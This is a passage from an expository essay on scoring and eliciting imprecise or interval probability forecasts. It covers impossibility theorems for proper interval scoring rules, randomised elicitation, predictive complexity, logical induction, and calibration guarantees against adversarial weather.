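An agent can round its credence only if it has a precise one. The forecaster with credence 1/√2 does, but another agent may know only that the value lies between 0.5 and 0.7, because the evidence doesn't narrow the range further or because the agent hasn't finished calculating. If that agent reports 0.6, a reader cannot distinguish it from an agent that settled on 0.6 after weighing plenty of evidence. Supporters of interval reports think an agent that knows only the range should report "between 0.5 and 0.7".

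Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn of ten balls. You saw three red balls go in and know nothing about the other seven. The chance of drawing red is at least 3/10, but nothing you know favours any particular number above that. They also compare two people asked about a coin. One has flipped it dozens of times and judges it fair, while the other has never seen it. Both might answer "one half", although only the first has evidence for it. On a view they take from the philosopher James Joyce, unspecific evidence supports a range of probabilities, and the width of the range roughly indicates how unspecific the evidence is.

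The width also matters to people who act on the forecast. Recall the farmer who can pay t to cover a crop worth 1, and who should do so if the probability of frost is above t. If t is 0.65, a forecast of 0.6 implies that the farmer should leave the crop uncovered. A forecast of 0.5 to 0.7 shows that the forecaster's information doesn't settle whether to cover it, so the farmer might look for a second opinion. Farmers whose t is below 0.5 or above 0.7 still get a clear answer.

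### Credal sets and their bounds

A credal set gives each event a *lower probability*, the smallest that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and an *upper probability*, the largest. For the urn of 100 balls of which 60 to 80 are red, the lower probability of drawing red is 0.6 and the upper probability is 0.8. The bounds for not drawing red are then 0.2 and 0.4.

An interval can contain less information than the set it summarizes. The urn's possible chances are the 21 numbers 0.60, 0.61 and so on up to 0.80, but an interval from 0.60 to 0.80 also includes every number between them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give a starker example, in which a coin is found outside a factory that makes only two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time. An interval from 1/4 to 3/4 includes 1/2, which is not the chance of heads for any coin from the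 factory.

Filling the gaps can add opinions that everyone rejects. Schervish and colleagues imagine two experts who agree that events A and B are independent. The first gives them probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, so their joint probability is 0.08. The second gives them 0.6 and 0.8, so their joint probability is 0.48. Averaging the two opinions gives each event probability 0.5 and a joint probability of 0.28. Independence would require 0.25, so the average makes the events dependent, contrary to both experts. A set that contains every average of its members is *convex*, and the smallest convex set containing a set of opinions is its *convex hull*. This example is a good reason not to assume convexity, as much of the literature does for convenience.

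### Paying for width

Scoring an interval by applying the Brier score to whichever end is closer to the outcome would lead everyone to report 0 to 1. For an interval from l to u, the loss is (1 − u)² if the event happens and l² if it doesn't, so reporting 0 to 1 always gives a loss of zero.

So the questioner has to penalize wide intervals. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, try adding the interval's width to the loss. Whatever happens, a report of 0.25 to 0.75 then loses 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625, while a report of exactly 0.5 loses 0.25. An agent whose honest report would be 0.25 to 0.75 therefore does better by reporting 0.5, which is more precise than its beliefs.

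A smaller charge doesn't solve the problem. If the charge is 0.3 times the width, a report of 0.3 to 0.7 loses 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21 whether or not the event happens. That is less than the 0.25 lost by reporting exactly 0.5 or the 0.30 lost by reporting 0 to 1. An agent with no idea and an agent with a firm credence of one half would both do best to report 0.3 to 0.7. The questioner could not tell them apart, because the charge determines the width of their reports, not how settled their beliefs are.

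Checking calibration has the same problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Ten daily rain forecasts of 0.6 to 0.8 pass if it rains on six, seven or eight of the days, while ten forecasts of 0 to 1 pass however many days it rains.

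### The impossibility theorem

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no adjustment of this kind can succeed, because no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for intervals. A rule is real-valued if the loss is an ordinary number fixed by the report and the outcome, and continuous if a tiny change in the report never makes the loss jump. The theorem also relies on a weak assumption about how the agent chooses, since an agent with many probabilities has no single expected loss to minimise. The assumption is that if one report never loses more than another, whatever the outcome, the agent has no ground for rejecting it in favour of the other.

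The proof is easiest to see by plotting each interval as a point, with its lower end on the horizontal axis and its upper end on the vertical axis. The intervals fill a triangle. If two different intervals have the same loss when the event happens, one of them has a loss at least as low as the other's when it doesn't. An agent whose belief is the other interval can then misreport without ever doing worse, so honesty is not the only best policy. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every point in the triangle a different loss for the case where the event happens.

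No continuous function can do that. If two points on a closed loop inside the triangle have different losses, the loss passes through every value in between along each side of the loop, so some point on one side has the same loss as a point on the other. Single probabilities don't have this problem because they lie on a line, which has no loops.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a similar topological argument to extend the theorem. They are interested in whether beliefs are accurate rather than in payments to forecasters, but the mathematics is the same. They show that these six assumptions cannot all be true:

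| Assumption | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Imprecision | A belief is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and every closed interval is a possible belief |
| Quantifiability | A single number measures how inaccurate a belief is |
| Extensionality | That number depends only on the belief and on whether the event happens |
| Continuity | Similar intervals are similarly inaccurate |
| Admissibility | If an agent counts one belief as rational, it also counts any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens |
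| Strict immodesty | A rational agent counts its own belief as the only rational one |

Small changes to the assumptions don't avoid the result. The proof already covers infinite penalties. Allowing a few discontinuities isn't enough either, because a rule that satisfied the other five assumptions would have to be discontinuous in every region of the triangle, however small. The result also holds for several events at once and for some quite different formal models of belief.

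Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give up strict immodesty. They argue that a rational agent should regard its own belief as rational but need not regard every other belief as irrational. This has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to elicit intervals. They prove that, under a few further plausible conditions, an interval's inaccuracy always equals that of some single number inside it. If the interval did better than that, it would beat some precise credence whatever happened, and if it did worse, a precise credence would beat it. For example, a score based on the midpoint gives "0 to 1" and "one half" the same inaccuracy.

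They don't regard this as a defect, because they think the case for intervals never depended on accuracy. A historian knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton chops. Someone who thinks that every nineteenth-century president had them is just as accurate about Arthur, on much worse evidence. Their view seems right as an account of belief, but it leaves a questioner with no way to reward an honest interval.

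### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to ranges for quantities that people eventually observe. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) describes how a US forecasting hub collected ranges for COVID-19 case numbers. The hub's assessors penalized each team for the width of its range and, if the true count fell outside the range, added a penalty that grew with the distance. This works because the count becomes known. A range for the probability of rain can't be scored this way, because people observe only whether it rains.

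The theorem also does not rule out eliciting one end of an interval at a time. Suppose the agent picks the report with the lowest worst-case expected loss over its credal set, a rule statisticians call Γ-Maximin. Seidenfeld and colleagues add 1 to the Brier loss whenever the event fails to happen. The lowest probability in the set is then always the worst case, so an agent with the interval 0.6 to 0.8 reports 0.6. If the 1 is instead added when the event happens, the worst case is 0.8 and the agent reports that.

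Adding these two losses fails, as the theorem implies. An agent that believes "0 to 1" loses 2 by reporting it, whatever happens, and 1.5 by reporting one half for both ends. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead compare reports by the loss for the lower end, and use the loss for the upper end only to break ties. This rule is strictly proper for cautious agents, but the two losses can't be amounts of the same currency, because the second, however large, must never outweigh the smallest difference in the first.

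### Penalties for two kinds of error

Konek thinks real-valued scores are worth having even if they cannot be strictly proper. Standard methods for training a neural network need a loss that changes smoothly with the output, and a dictionary ordering does not provide one.

He represents a belief by the bets it recommends. If a ticket pays 1 when it rains, a forecaster with the interval l to u will buy it at any price below l, sell it at any price above u, and abstain in between. The forecaster makes a *type 1 error* by accepting a bet that loses and a *type 2 error* by passing up a bet that would have won. Wider intervals lead to fewer type 1 errors and more type 2 errors.

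In a simple version, the prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and type 1 errors count double. The total penalty is then

2(1 − u)² + (1 − l)² if it rains,

2l² + u² if it doesn't.

If both kinds of error counted equally and the interval shrank to one number, this loss would be proportional to the Brier score. With double weight on type 1 errors, a report of 1/3 to 2/3 loses about 0.67 whatever happens, while a report of exactly one half loses 0.75 and a report of 0 to 1 loses 1. So a forecaster with a firm credence of one half would lose less by misreporting it as the interval from 1/3 to 2/3.

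A report survives if no other report beats it in both kinds of weather. Calculus shows that the surviving reports are the intervals whose upper odds are four times their lower odds, where four is the square of the weight on type 1 errors. The intervals from 1/3 to 2/3 and from 0.5 to 0.8 both survive, but the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't. Its odds are 1.5 and 4, so it would survive only if type 1 errors counted about 1.63 times as much as type 2 errors. To make an honest interval a sensible report, the questioner would need to know the ratio of its upper odds to its lower odds in advance.

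Konek's aim is consistent with this limitation. For every coherent credal set, he wants there to be a penalty under which no rival report does better in every outcome, and he wants the same penalty to rule out incoherent reports. For three outcomes, he gives a construction that he calls "lamentably baroque", and whether it rules out incoherent reports depends on two conjectures that he doesn't prove.

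He also accepts that such scores encourage tactical reporting, and argues that this can be useful. Some forecasters are so afraid of being wrong that their intervals are too wide to guide anyone, and a score that pushes them towards narrower intervals may draw out information they would otherwise withhold. Public health officials might want the opposite, for experts to report as if they were more afraid of making false claims than they are. This is a reasonable defence of the scores as management tools, but as a way to find out what the forecaster believes, they have the same flaw as the simple penalty for width.

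### Scoring the decision that follows

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, think earlier attempts to evaluate intervals failed because they left out how the intervals would be used. In their scheme, a user receives the credal set and takes the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The forecaster's score is the user's resulting loss. To summarise performance over many occasions, they again use the worst case, this time over the set of probabilities that describes the data.

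If the frost forecast is 0.6 to 0.8, leaving the crop uncovered has a worst-case expected loss of 0.8. Covering it costs t for certain, so the farmer covers whenever t is below 0.8. Reports of 0.1 to 0.8 and of exactly 0.8 would lead to the same decision and the same score, so scoring the forecaster by the farmer's losses gives no incentive to report the lower end honestly.

Now suppose a gambler can buy a ticket that pays 1 if there is frost. The worst case for the gambler is a probability of 0.6, so a cautious gambler buys only at prices below that. A single report of 0.8 would serve the farmer well but mislead the gambler. Fröhlich and Williamson show more generally that a forecaster may need an imprecise report when it doesn't know the user's losses in advance. I think this is the best practical argument for intervals, and it doesn't depend on any view about evidence.

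Fröhlich and Williamson find that under this scheme the interval with the best score need not be calibrated, whereas for precise forecasts scoring well and being calibrated go together. They also consider only imprecision that comes from data whose probabilities vary, like tosses of coins with different biases, and set aside how to add the forecaster's own ignorance. An agent with an unfinished calculation has only ignorance to report, since there is one number and the agent doesn't know it.

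### Drawing the combination at random

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, begin with an impossibility theorem that doesn't rely on continuity. They require an honest report to have at least as high an expected score as any other report under every probability in the agent's set. If an agent believes "0 to 1", that report must therefore score at least as well as "0.7" when the probability is 0.7. But if an agent has a credence of exactly 0.7, "0.7" must score at least as well as "0 to 1" at that same probability. The two reports therefore have the same expected score at 0.7, and the same argument works for every other number and every other interval. Only a constant score meets the requirement, and it gives the agent no incentive to report honestly.

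Their solution is for the decision maker to announce how she will turn the interval into a decision. She announces only that she will draw a weight λ at random between 0 and 1. After receiving the interval, she acts on the number (1 − λ) × lower end + λ × upper end, and the agent receives a share of the result. She doesn't announce a fixed method, such as taking the midpoint, because an agent that believes "0.6 to 0.8" could then report 0.7 and do equally well.

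Suppose that her loss is the Brier loss and that every λ is equally likely. The agent works out its expected loss by combining the ends of its own belief with the same λ. If its report is off by r at the lower end and by s at the upper end, the extra loss averages

(r² + rs + s²)/3,

which is zero only if both ends are correct. For an agent that believes "0.6 to 0.8", this gives:

| Report | Extra expected loss |
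| --- | --- |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 |
| exactly 0.7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.0033 |
| exactly 0.6 | 0.0133 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0933 |

Singh and colleagues simulate an agent whose belief is the interval 0.4 to 0.6 and find the same pattern. Reporting 0.5 scores as well as the honest report when the weight is fixed at one half, but the honest report scores higher than any other when the weight is random.

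However, the calculation oddly makes the agent's chance of rain depend on a draw that has nothing to do with the weather. If λ comes out as 0, the agent must treat the chance as 0.6, and if λ comes out as 1, it must treat the chance as 0.8. For an agent that believes "0 to 1", an honest report loses 1/3 on average over the draw, whether or not it rains, while a report of one half loses 1/4 in both cases. Yet by the method above, the agent expects to lose only 1/6 by being honest.

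An agent that simply compared 1/3 with 1/4 would report one half. The theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues applies here too, because averaging over the draw makes the score an ordinary continuous function of the report and the outcome. The randomised rule is strictly proper only for agents that use the decision maker's random weight to resolve their own doubt.

### Asking for every acceptable forecast

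Schervish and colleagues offer the agent a strictly proper scoring rule for single numbers, rather than for intervals, and ask which forecasts it would be willing to submit. The answer depends on how the agent makes decisions with a credal set, and they compare three decision rules.

Under *E-admissibility*, a forecast is acceptable if it is the best one for at least one probability in the agent's credal set. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in that set, even if the set has gaps.

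Under *Maximality*, a forecast is acceptable unless some rival has a lower expected loss for every probability in the set. An agent that believes "either 0.6 or 0.8" will also accept 0.7. A higher forecast has a greater expected loss than 0.7 if the probability is 0.6, and a lower forecast has a greater expected loss if the probability is 0.8, so no rival is better in both cases. The same argument applies to every number between 0.6 and 0.8, so the acceptable forecasts form the convex hull of the agent's set.

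Γ-Maximin produces only one forecast. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from any report above one half is greatest at the lowest probability in the set. For "0.6 to 0.8", a report of 0.7 has a worst-case expected loss of 0.25 and a report of 0.6 has one of 0.24, which is the minimum. The results for the two beliefs are:

| Decision rule | Belief: 0.6 to 0.8 | Belief: either 0.6 or 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
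| E-admissibility | Every number from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 only |
| Maximality | Every number from 0.6 to 0.8 | Every number from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Γ-Maximin, Brier score | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lists under E-admissibility and Maximality are the same for every strictly proper rule, but the single forecast under Γ-Maximin depends on the rule. For the belief "0.5 to 0.7", a cautious agent reports 0.5 under the Brier score, because that report loses the same amount whatever happens. Under another strictly proper rule, given by Schervish and colleagues, the same agent would report about 0.577, because that is the report with equal losses under that rule.

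This method recovers more than any of the others, since it can distinguish a set with gaps from an interval. But the scoring rule applies only to the forecast the agent finally submits, so it discourages forecasts outside the agent's list without giving the agent a reason to disclose the whole list. A questioner who receives the single answer 0.6 also can't tell a cautious agent with a wide interval from an agent with a credence of exactly 0.6. The method shows that a credal set has a definite effect on an agent's choices, but not that a payment can get the agent to reveal the set.

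### Sequences that only an interval fits

The arguments for intervals so far have been based on what the agent knows. In *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, Gert de Cooman and Jasper De Bock (2022) argue that some sequences of outcomes call for an interval regardless of that knowledge.

They build on a definition of randomness in terms of betting. A gambler starts with limited money, cannot borrow, and bets on each outcome at prices set by the forecast, using a strategy that a computer could carry out. A sequence is random for a forecast if no such gambler can increase their money without limit. With an interval forecast of 0.6 to 0.8, the gambler pays 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and receives 0.6 for selling one.

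If a coin's chance of heads alternates between 0.6 on odd tosses and 0.8 on even ones, a typical sequence of tosses is random for the constant interval from 0.6 to 0.8, but not for any constant number. Against a constant forecast of 0.7, for example, a gambler could profit by betting against heads on odd tosses and on heads on even ones. The interval isn't necessary here, though, because the sequence is also random for a precise forecast that alternates between 0.6 and 0.8.

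De Cooman and De Bock prove that this escape is not always available, because some sequences are random for a constant interval but not for any more precise computable forecasting system, even one that changes its forecast from toss to toss. The restriction to computable systems is necessary. A forecaster that knew every outcome in advance could give each one probability 1, and no gambler would profit from those prices. The theorem therefore concerns what forecasters with ordinary computers can achieve, and it doesn't show that the world contains imprecise chances.

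The theorem is also about infinite sequences. No finite record can prove that a sequence is of this kind, so a forecaster who reports a wide interval cannot use the theorem to justify it. But the theorem does show that a forecaster may be unable to replace an interval with something more precise, however long it studies the data.

### Whether an unfinished calculation is an interval belief

An agent that has worked out only that 1/√2 lies between 0.70 and 0.71 doesn't seem to have a credal set. Its credence is a single number that it hasn't finished computing. On this objection, the interval describes how far the computation has got, not what the agent believes, so reporting it doesn't answer a request for the agent's belief. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler note a related distinction between "imprecise" and "indeterminate" probabilities, which they trace to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Roughly, a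 probability is imprecise if there is a single number that nobody has identified exactly, and indeterminate if there is no such number.

There is also a practical objection. An agent that knows its value lies between 0.5 and 0.7 may have some idea of where in that range it will turn out to be. If every position seems equally likely, the average is 0.6, and reporting 0.6 minimises the expected Brier loss. The agent can then report that number and doesn't need an interval.

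A defender of intervals can reply that the agent has to answer now. The finished number can't guide any bet or decision the agent makes today, and a belief that guides nothing isn't really a belief. Suppose two agents run the same program, one for a second and the other for a year. The objection implies that they have the same credence throughout, although they would sensibly accept different bets. Reporting an average doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the agent needs probabilities for the possible final values. Those probabilities may also take work to compute, and at some point the agent has to stop with a range and no opinion about where in that range the value lies.

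How well this reply works depends on what kind of number the credence is. If the credence is computable, the agent can make the interval as narrow as it likes, so a rounded number with a stated tolerance conveys everything the interval would. If the agent can only approach the value from below, no general method will bring the upper end down to the value, and the range may be the most the agent can honestly guarantee. One can also read probabilities that add up to less than one as a credal set, by letting the missing part go to any of the outcomes. If the value is only limit computable, the agent may have no informative interval to offer, because its next guess can fall outside any range suggested by the earlier ones.

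Someone deciding whether to pay for more evidence or for more computing time also needs to know why the interval is wide, and the two endpoints don't contain that information. Looking inside the urn would narrow "60 to 80 out of 100", but further calculation would not. If the width comes from an unfinished computation, further calculation would narrow the interval and more evidence would not.

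## The view that the whole run of forecasts should be scored

An agent whose credence is only limit computable has no exact number to round and may have no informative range to report. It can still report an estimate today, keep calculating, and report a better one tomorrow. On the third view, the questioner should therefore judge the method behind the reports over its whole run, either by adding up the losses or by checking whether anyone could keep making money by betting at the reported probabilities.

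Scoring the whole run helps even the forecaster with credence 1/√2. Suppose one such event comes up every day. Reporting 0.71 each time adds about 0.000008 a day to the expected Brier loss, or about 8 over a million days, and the total grows without limit. If the forecaster instead adds digits over time so that the error on day t is at most 1/t, the extra expected loss that day is at most 1/t². Six decimal places are enough on day one million. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below 1.65, the forecaster's expected loss over the whole run is less than 1.65 above that of someone who could report the credence exactly, even though none of the reports equals it.

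Adding up proper scores does not weaken the incentive to be honest on any single day, as long as that day's report does not affect later questions or outcomes.

### Comparing a forecaster with every rival

An agent that cannot bound its own error cannot promise that its report on day t will be within 1/t of its credence. It can still compare its total loss with the total losses of other methods on the same outcomes without knowing the true probabilities.

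Suppose a forecaster is scored by the log score and starts with equal weights on 1,000 forecasting methods. After each outcome, it multiplies each method's weight by the probability that the method gave to that outcome, and its next forecast is the weighted average of the methods' forecasts. The combined forecasts give the whole run of outcomes a probability equal to the plain average of the 1,000 methods' probabilities for that run. This average is at least a thousandth of the largest of those probabilities, so the forecaster's total log loss exceeds the best method's by at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, however long the run.

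A scoring rule is *mixable* if a trick of this kind works for it. More exactly, there must be a positive number η such that, for any forecasts p₁, p₂, ... and any weights w₁, w₂, ... that add up to one, some single forecast has a loss of at most

−(1/η) ln(w₁e^(−ηS(p₁, y)) + w₂e^(−ηS(p₂, y)) + ...)

both when y is 0 and when y is 1. The largest possible η is 1 for the log score and 2 for the Brier score, so under the Brier score the forecaster's excess over the best of 1,000 methods is at most half as large, about 3.5.

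The trick also works for an infinite list if the forecaster gives the i-th method a starting weight of 1/2^i. The forecaster's excess over that method is then at most i ln 2/η. Ideally, the list would contain every forecasting method that a program could carry out, but no program can produce exactly that list, because no general test identifies the programs that will always deliver a forecast. In the 1990s Vladimir Vovk and Chris Watkins introduced *predictive complexity* to avoid this problem. *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (Vovk, 2015) explains the idea briefly.

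A *loss process* gives a method's total loss after every possible history. For each history there is a forecast p such that the total rises by exactly S(p, y) if the next outcome is y. In a *superloss process*, the total rises by S(p, y) or more. This looser definition admits totals that a program can only approach from above, lowering its estimate as it works. A program can list all the superloss processes of this kind and, if the scoring rule is mixable, combine them in the same way as the 1,000 methods. No process on the list beats the combination by more than a constant, however long the history. The combined total is the history's predictive complexity. Vovk describes it as the loss of an ideal strategy that may take infinitely long to compute. (Under the log score it is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability that the universal semimeasure gives to the history.)

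A judge cannot compute this ideal loss exactly but can approach it from above with successively lower estimates, so the judge can prove that a forecaster did badly but not that it did well. If the estimate has fallen to 100 and the forecaster has lost 150, the forecaster is at least 50 worse than the ideal. Further computation may widen this gap, and there is no general method for determining when the gap has stopped growing. The unknown constants also make the comparison nearly meaningless for short runs.

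For many sources of data, the ideal loss agrees with an ordinary expected loss. In *Predictive Complexity and Generalized Entropy Rate of Stationary Ergodic Processes*, Ghosh and Nandakumar (2012) prove this, under some technical conditions, for sources whose statistics do not change over time and whose long-run averages are the same on almost every run. For these sources, predictive complexity per outcome approaches the lowest achievable expected loss per outcome. For independent events with probability 1/√2, this loss is about 0.207 under the Brier score, the same as the unavoidable loss for a single event.

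### Methods that are optimal under one score but not another

Vovk calls a method optimal for an infinite sequence of outcomes if its total loss never exceeds the predictive complexity by more than some fixed amount. He proves that a method optimal under the log score is also optimal under every computable, proper and mixable rule.

The proof turns a rival under one score into a rival under another. Suppose a rival's total Brier loss is L. Vovk shows that

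2L + (the forecaster's log loss) − 2 × (the forecaster's Brier loss)

is a superloss process for the log score. If the rival beats the forecaster by 10 under the Brier score, this new process beats the forecaster by 20 under the log score. A forecaster that no rival can beat by an unlimited amount under the log score is therefore equally safe under the Brier score.

The converse is false. Suppose that every outcome is 0 and that the forecaster reports a probability of t^−0.6 at each step t from step 2 onwards. The Brier loss at step t is t^−1.2, and these losses add up to less than 5 over an infinite run. The log loss at step t is −ln(1 − t^−0.6), which is more than t^−0.6, so the log losses have an infinite sum.

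| Step t | Forecast at that step | Total Brier loss so far | Total log loss so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.063 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 3.8 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 4.3 | 628 |

This forecaster is optimal under the Brier score, since no rival can beat its total score by more than 5. But its forecasts over the first million steps add up to about 625, so it predicted about 625 events, and none happened. The log score reflects this failure. A forecaster that reported 1/t² instead would lose less than 0.7 in total under the log score, no matter how long the run is.

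The log and Brier scores differ in how much weight they give to farmers with extreme thresholds, who can cover their crops for almost nothing or only at nearly the full value of the crop. If w(t) is the weight on farmers with threshold t, Vovk's criteria for smooth rules depend on the product t(1 − t)w(t). A smooth rule is mixable if this product has an upper limit, and it can replace the log score in the theorem if the product also stays above some positive number. The product is 1 at every threshold for the log score. For the Brier score it is 2t(1 − t), which shrinks to zero at both ends, so a long series of small errors near 0 or 1 can add almost nothing to the loss.

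Vovk concludes that researchers comparing prediction algorithms should prefer the log score because it is the most selective. He also reports the usual complaint that good algorithms often have an infinite average log loss on large test sets. Many experimenters avoid this by keeping every forecast between, say, 0.01 and 0.99. Vovk shows that the choice of score then doesn't affect which methods are optimal, but this is because the limits exclude the forecasts on which the scores disagree. In the example, the forecaster and every rival would have to report 0.01 at every step from 2,155 onwards.

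### Prices that nobody can exploit for ever

A gambler who sold that forecaster one ticket at each step, priced at the stated probability and paying 1 if the event happened, would have collected about 625 over the million steps and paid out nothing. This suggests judging a run of forecasts by whether anyone can profit from it. Logical induction applies this test to claims that an agent could in principle settle by reasoning alone, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7".

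In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) construct a reasoner that writes a finite table of sentences and their prices every day. Each price is a fraction between 0 and 1, and any sentence not in the table has a price of 0. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its listed prices. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

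On each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value under every assignment of true and false that the sentences proved so far have not ruled out. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the reasoner. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

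Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem prover proves the sentence, every share is certain to be worth 1, and the trader gains 0.5 a day from then on. The trader risked only the cost of the shares bought before the proof, so this reasoner fails the criterion. To meet the criterion, every price must also converge to a limit, because if a price keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader can buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high.

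To construct a reasoner that passes, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the efficient traders, limit how much each can lose, and combine them into one trader in which traders further down the list have less influence. Each day the reasoner searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices might not exist if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5, a trader who buys below 0.5 and sells at 0.5 or above will profit at any price the reasoner sets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader who goes from buying to selling must then pass through a price at which they do neither, and the reasoner can choose that price.

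In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They call reasoners that pass their test logical inductors, and designed them for only two of the properties: a program can compute the probabilities at each stage, and efficient traders cannot exploit the reasoner. The other ten follow. For example, the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every sentence that the theorem prover's axioms prove, 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for the rest. These limits are limit computable, but no program can approach all of them from below, so no program can compute them all to whatever accuracy is requested.

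### What a price promises on a given day

For a logical inductor, an honest report on day n is the price in that day's table, at which the reasoner is willing to trade. This gives a definite meaning to "best current estimate", the most permissive of the three senses of honesty. The reasoner does not have to report its limiting belief, which it does not yet have. For a claim about a digit of π, the limiting price is 0 or 1, so asking for the limit would mean asking for the answer. If no efficient method predicts distant digits, a logical inductor learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 0.10 until it can calculate the digit.

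Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a reasoner's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the logical induction criterion. A logical inductor could therefore set every price to 0 on day 23, so a questioner who has only that day's table cannot rely on it. For the same reason, no finite record can show that a reasoner meets the criterion.

The reasoner also cannot calculate how long the questioner should wait. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any small margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. Someone could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is still too low after the named day. The search finds a proof if there is one. Otherwise the price tends to a limit below 1, so it is eventually too low for a small enough margin.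 This test would always give an answer, which is impossible because no program can decide provability in any consistent theory strong enough to describe computation.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "ultimately impractical". The criterion is more useful as an account of what makes a changing series of credences reasonable than as a way to grade any one report.

### Calibration against a hostile rainmaker

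Nobody can compute predictive complexity or test a reasoner against every trader, so in practice people often check calibration instead. But even sensible forecasts can fail this check. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false, depending on a digit of π that the reasoner cannot predict, so the right probability for each sentence is about 0.5. The seventh cluster contains a million sentences, while the first six contain 111,111 in total, so if the seventh is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the eighth is then false, that share falls to 10% or less. A reasoner that gives the right probability throughout will therefore look badly calibrated most of the time.

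In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration on every sequence of outcomes. An opponent who controls the snow and sees each day's forecast first can defeat any such forecaster by making it snow when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5 and keeping the day dry otherwise. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and in that group the average forecast is always at least 0.5 away from the actual frequency of snow. Computing power doesn't help a forecaster that follows a program, because the opponent can run the same program.

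The sentence about its own price creates a similar problem for a logical inductor, which follows a deterministic program. The inductor can still have a calibration guarantee because that guarantee is weaker in two ways. It groups forecasts using boundaries that fade in gradually, so it doesn't test for a sudden jump at 0.5. And if the frequency of true sentences never settles, the guarantee is only that this frequency keeps returning close to the stated range.

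Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, argues that failures of calibration are the rule among possible weather records. He imagines two players who take turns adding a finite stretch to an endless record. One wants a given forecaster to be calibrated, and the other wants it to fail. On each turn, the second player uses the Oakes and Dawid trick until the average error on either the high-forecast days or the low-forecast days is at least 0.25. The first player can reduce this error only temporarily, so the second always wins. The forecaster therefore fails on sequences that are "typical" in the topological sense. Since there are only countably many computable forecasters, a typical sequence is one on which they all fail.

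Typical in this sense does not mean probable, and Belot's result gives no reason to think that real weather behaves like his second player. Dawid had already proved that a forecaster who updates a probability distribution by Bayes' rule assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. Belot takes the conflict between these results as a reason to doubt that rationality requires such confidence. The conflict also means that a questioner should not expect an honest deterministic agent to be calibrated on every possible sequence.

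### Randomised forecasts and the size of the grid

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can still guarantee calibration in the long run against an opponent who chooses the weather, if the forecaster draws each forecast at random and the opponent has to choose before seeing the draw. Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that they circulated the result in 1991 but did not publish it until 1998, after several journals had rejected it because it "cannot be true".

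Hart's proof treats forecasting as a T-day game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". Each day, the forecaster must choose one of N evenly spaced probabilities. The calibration error is the average, over all T days, of the distance between the day's forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. It can then work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the grid, which adds an error of at most 1/(2N). The rest of the error comes from luck, which typically moves the number of rainy days among n days with the same forecast by at most about ½√n. With N different forecasts spread over T days, the average error from luck is at most ½√(N/T), which is no more than 1/(2N) once T is at least N³. The total expected error is then at most 1/N.

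The forecaster does not know the rainmaker's strategy. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that if one player has a good reply to every randomised strategy of the other, that player also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them. The theorem applies to games with finitely many moves, so Hart needs a finite grid and a fixed number of days. With ten possible forecasts, the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 0.1 over 1,000 days, and with 100 forecasts, at most 0.01 over a million days.

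This guarantee undermines calibration as a test of honesty. A forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass, so passing does not show that the forecaster has reported its beliefs, or that it has any worth reporting.

Calibration requires very little randomness. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster found a method that computes a deterministic forecast and then randomly rounds it to a grid with spacing Δ. V'yugin (2008) reports in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that this keeps the calibration error within Δ.

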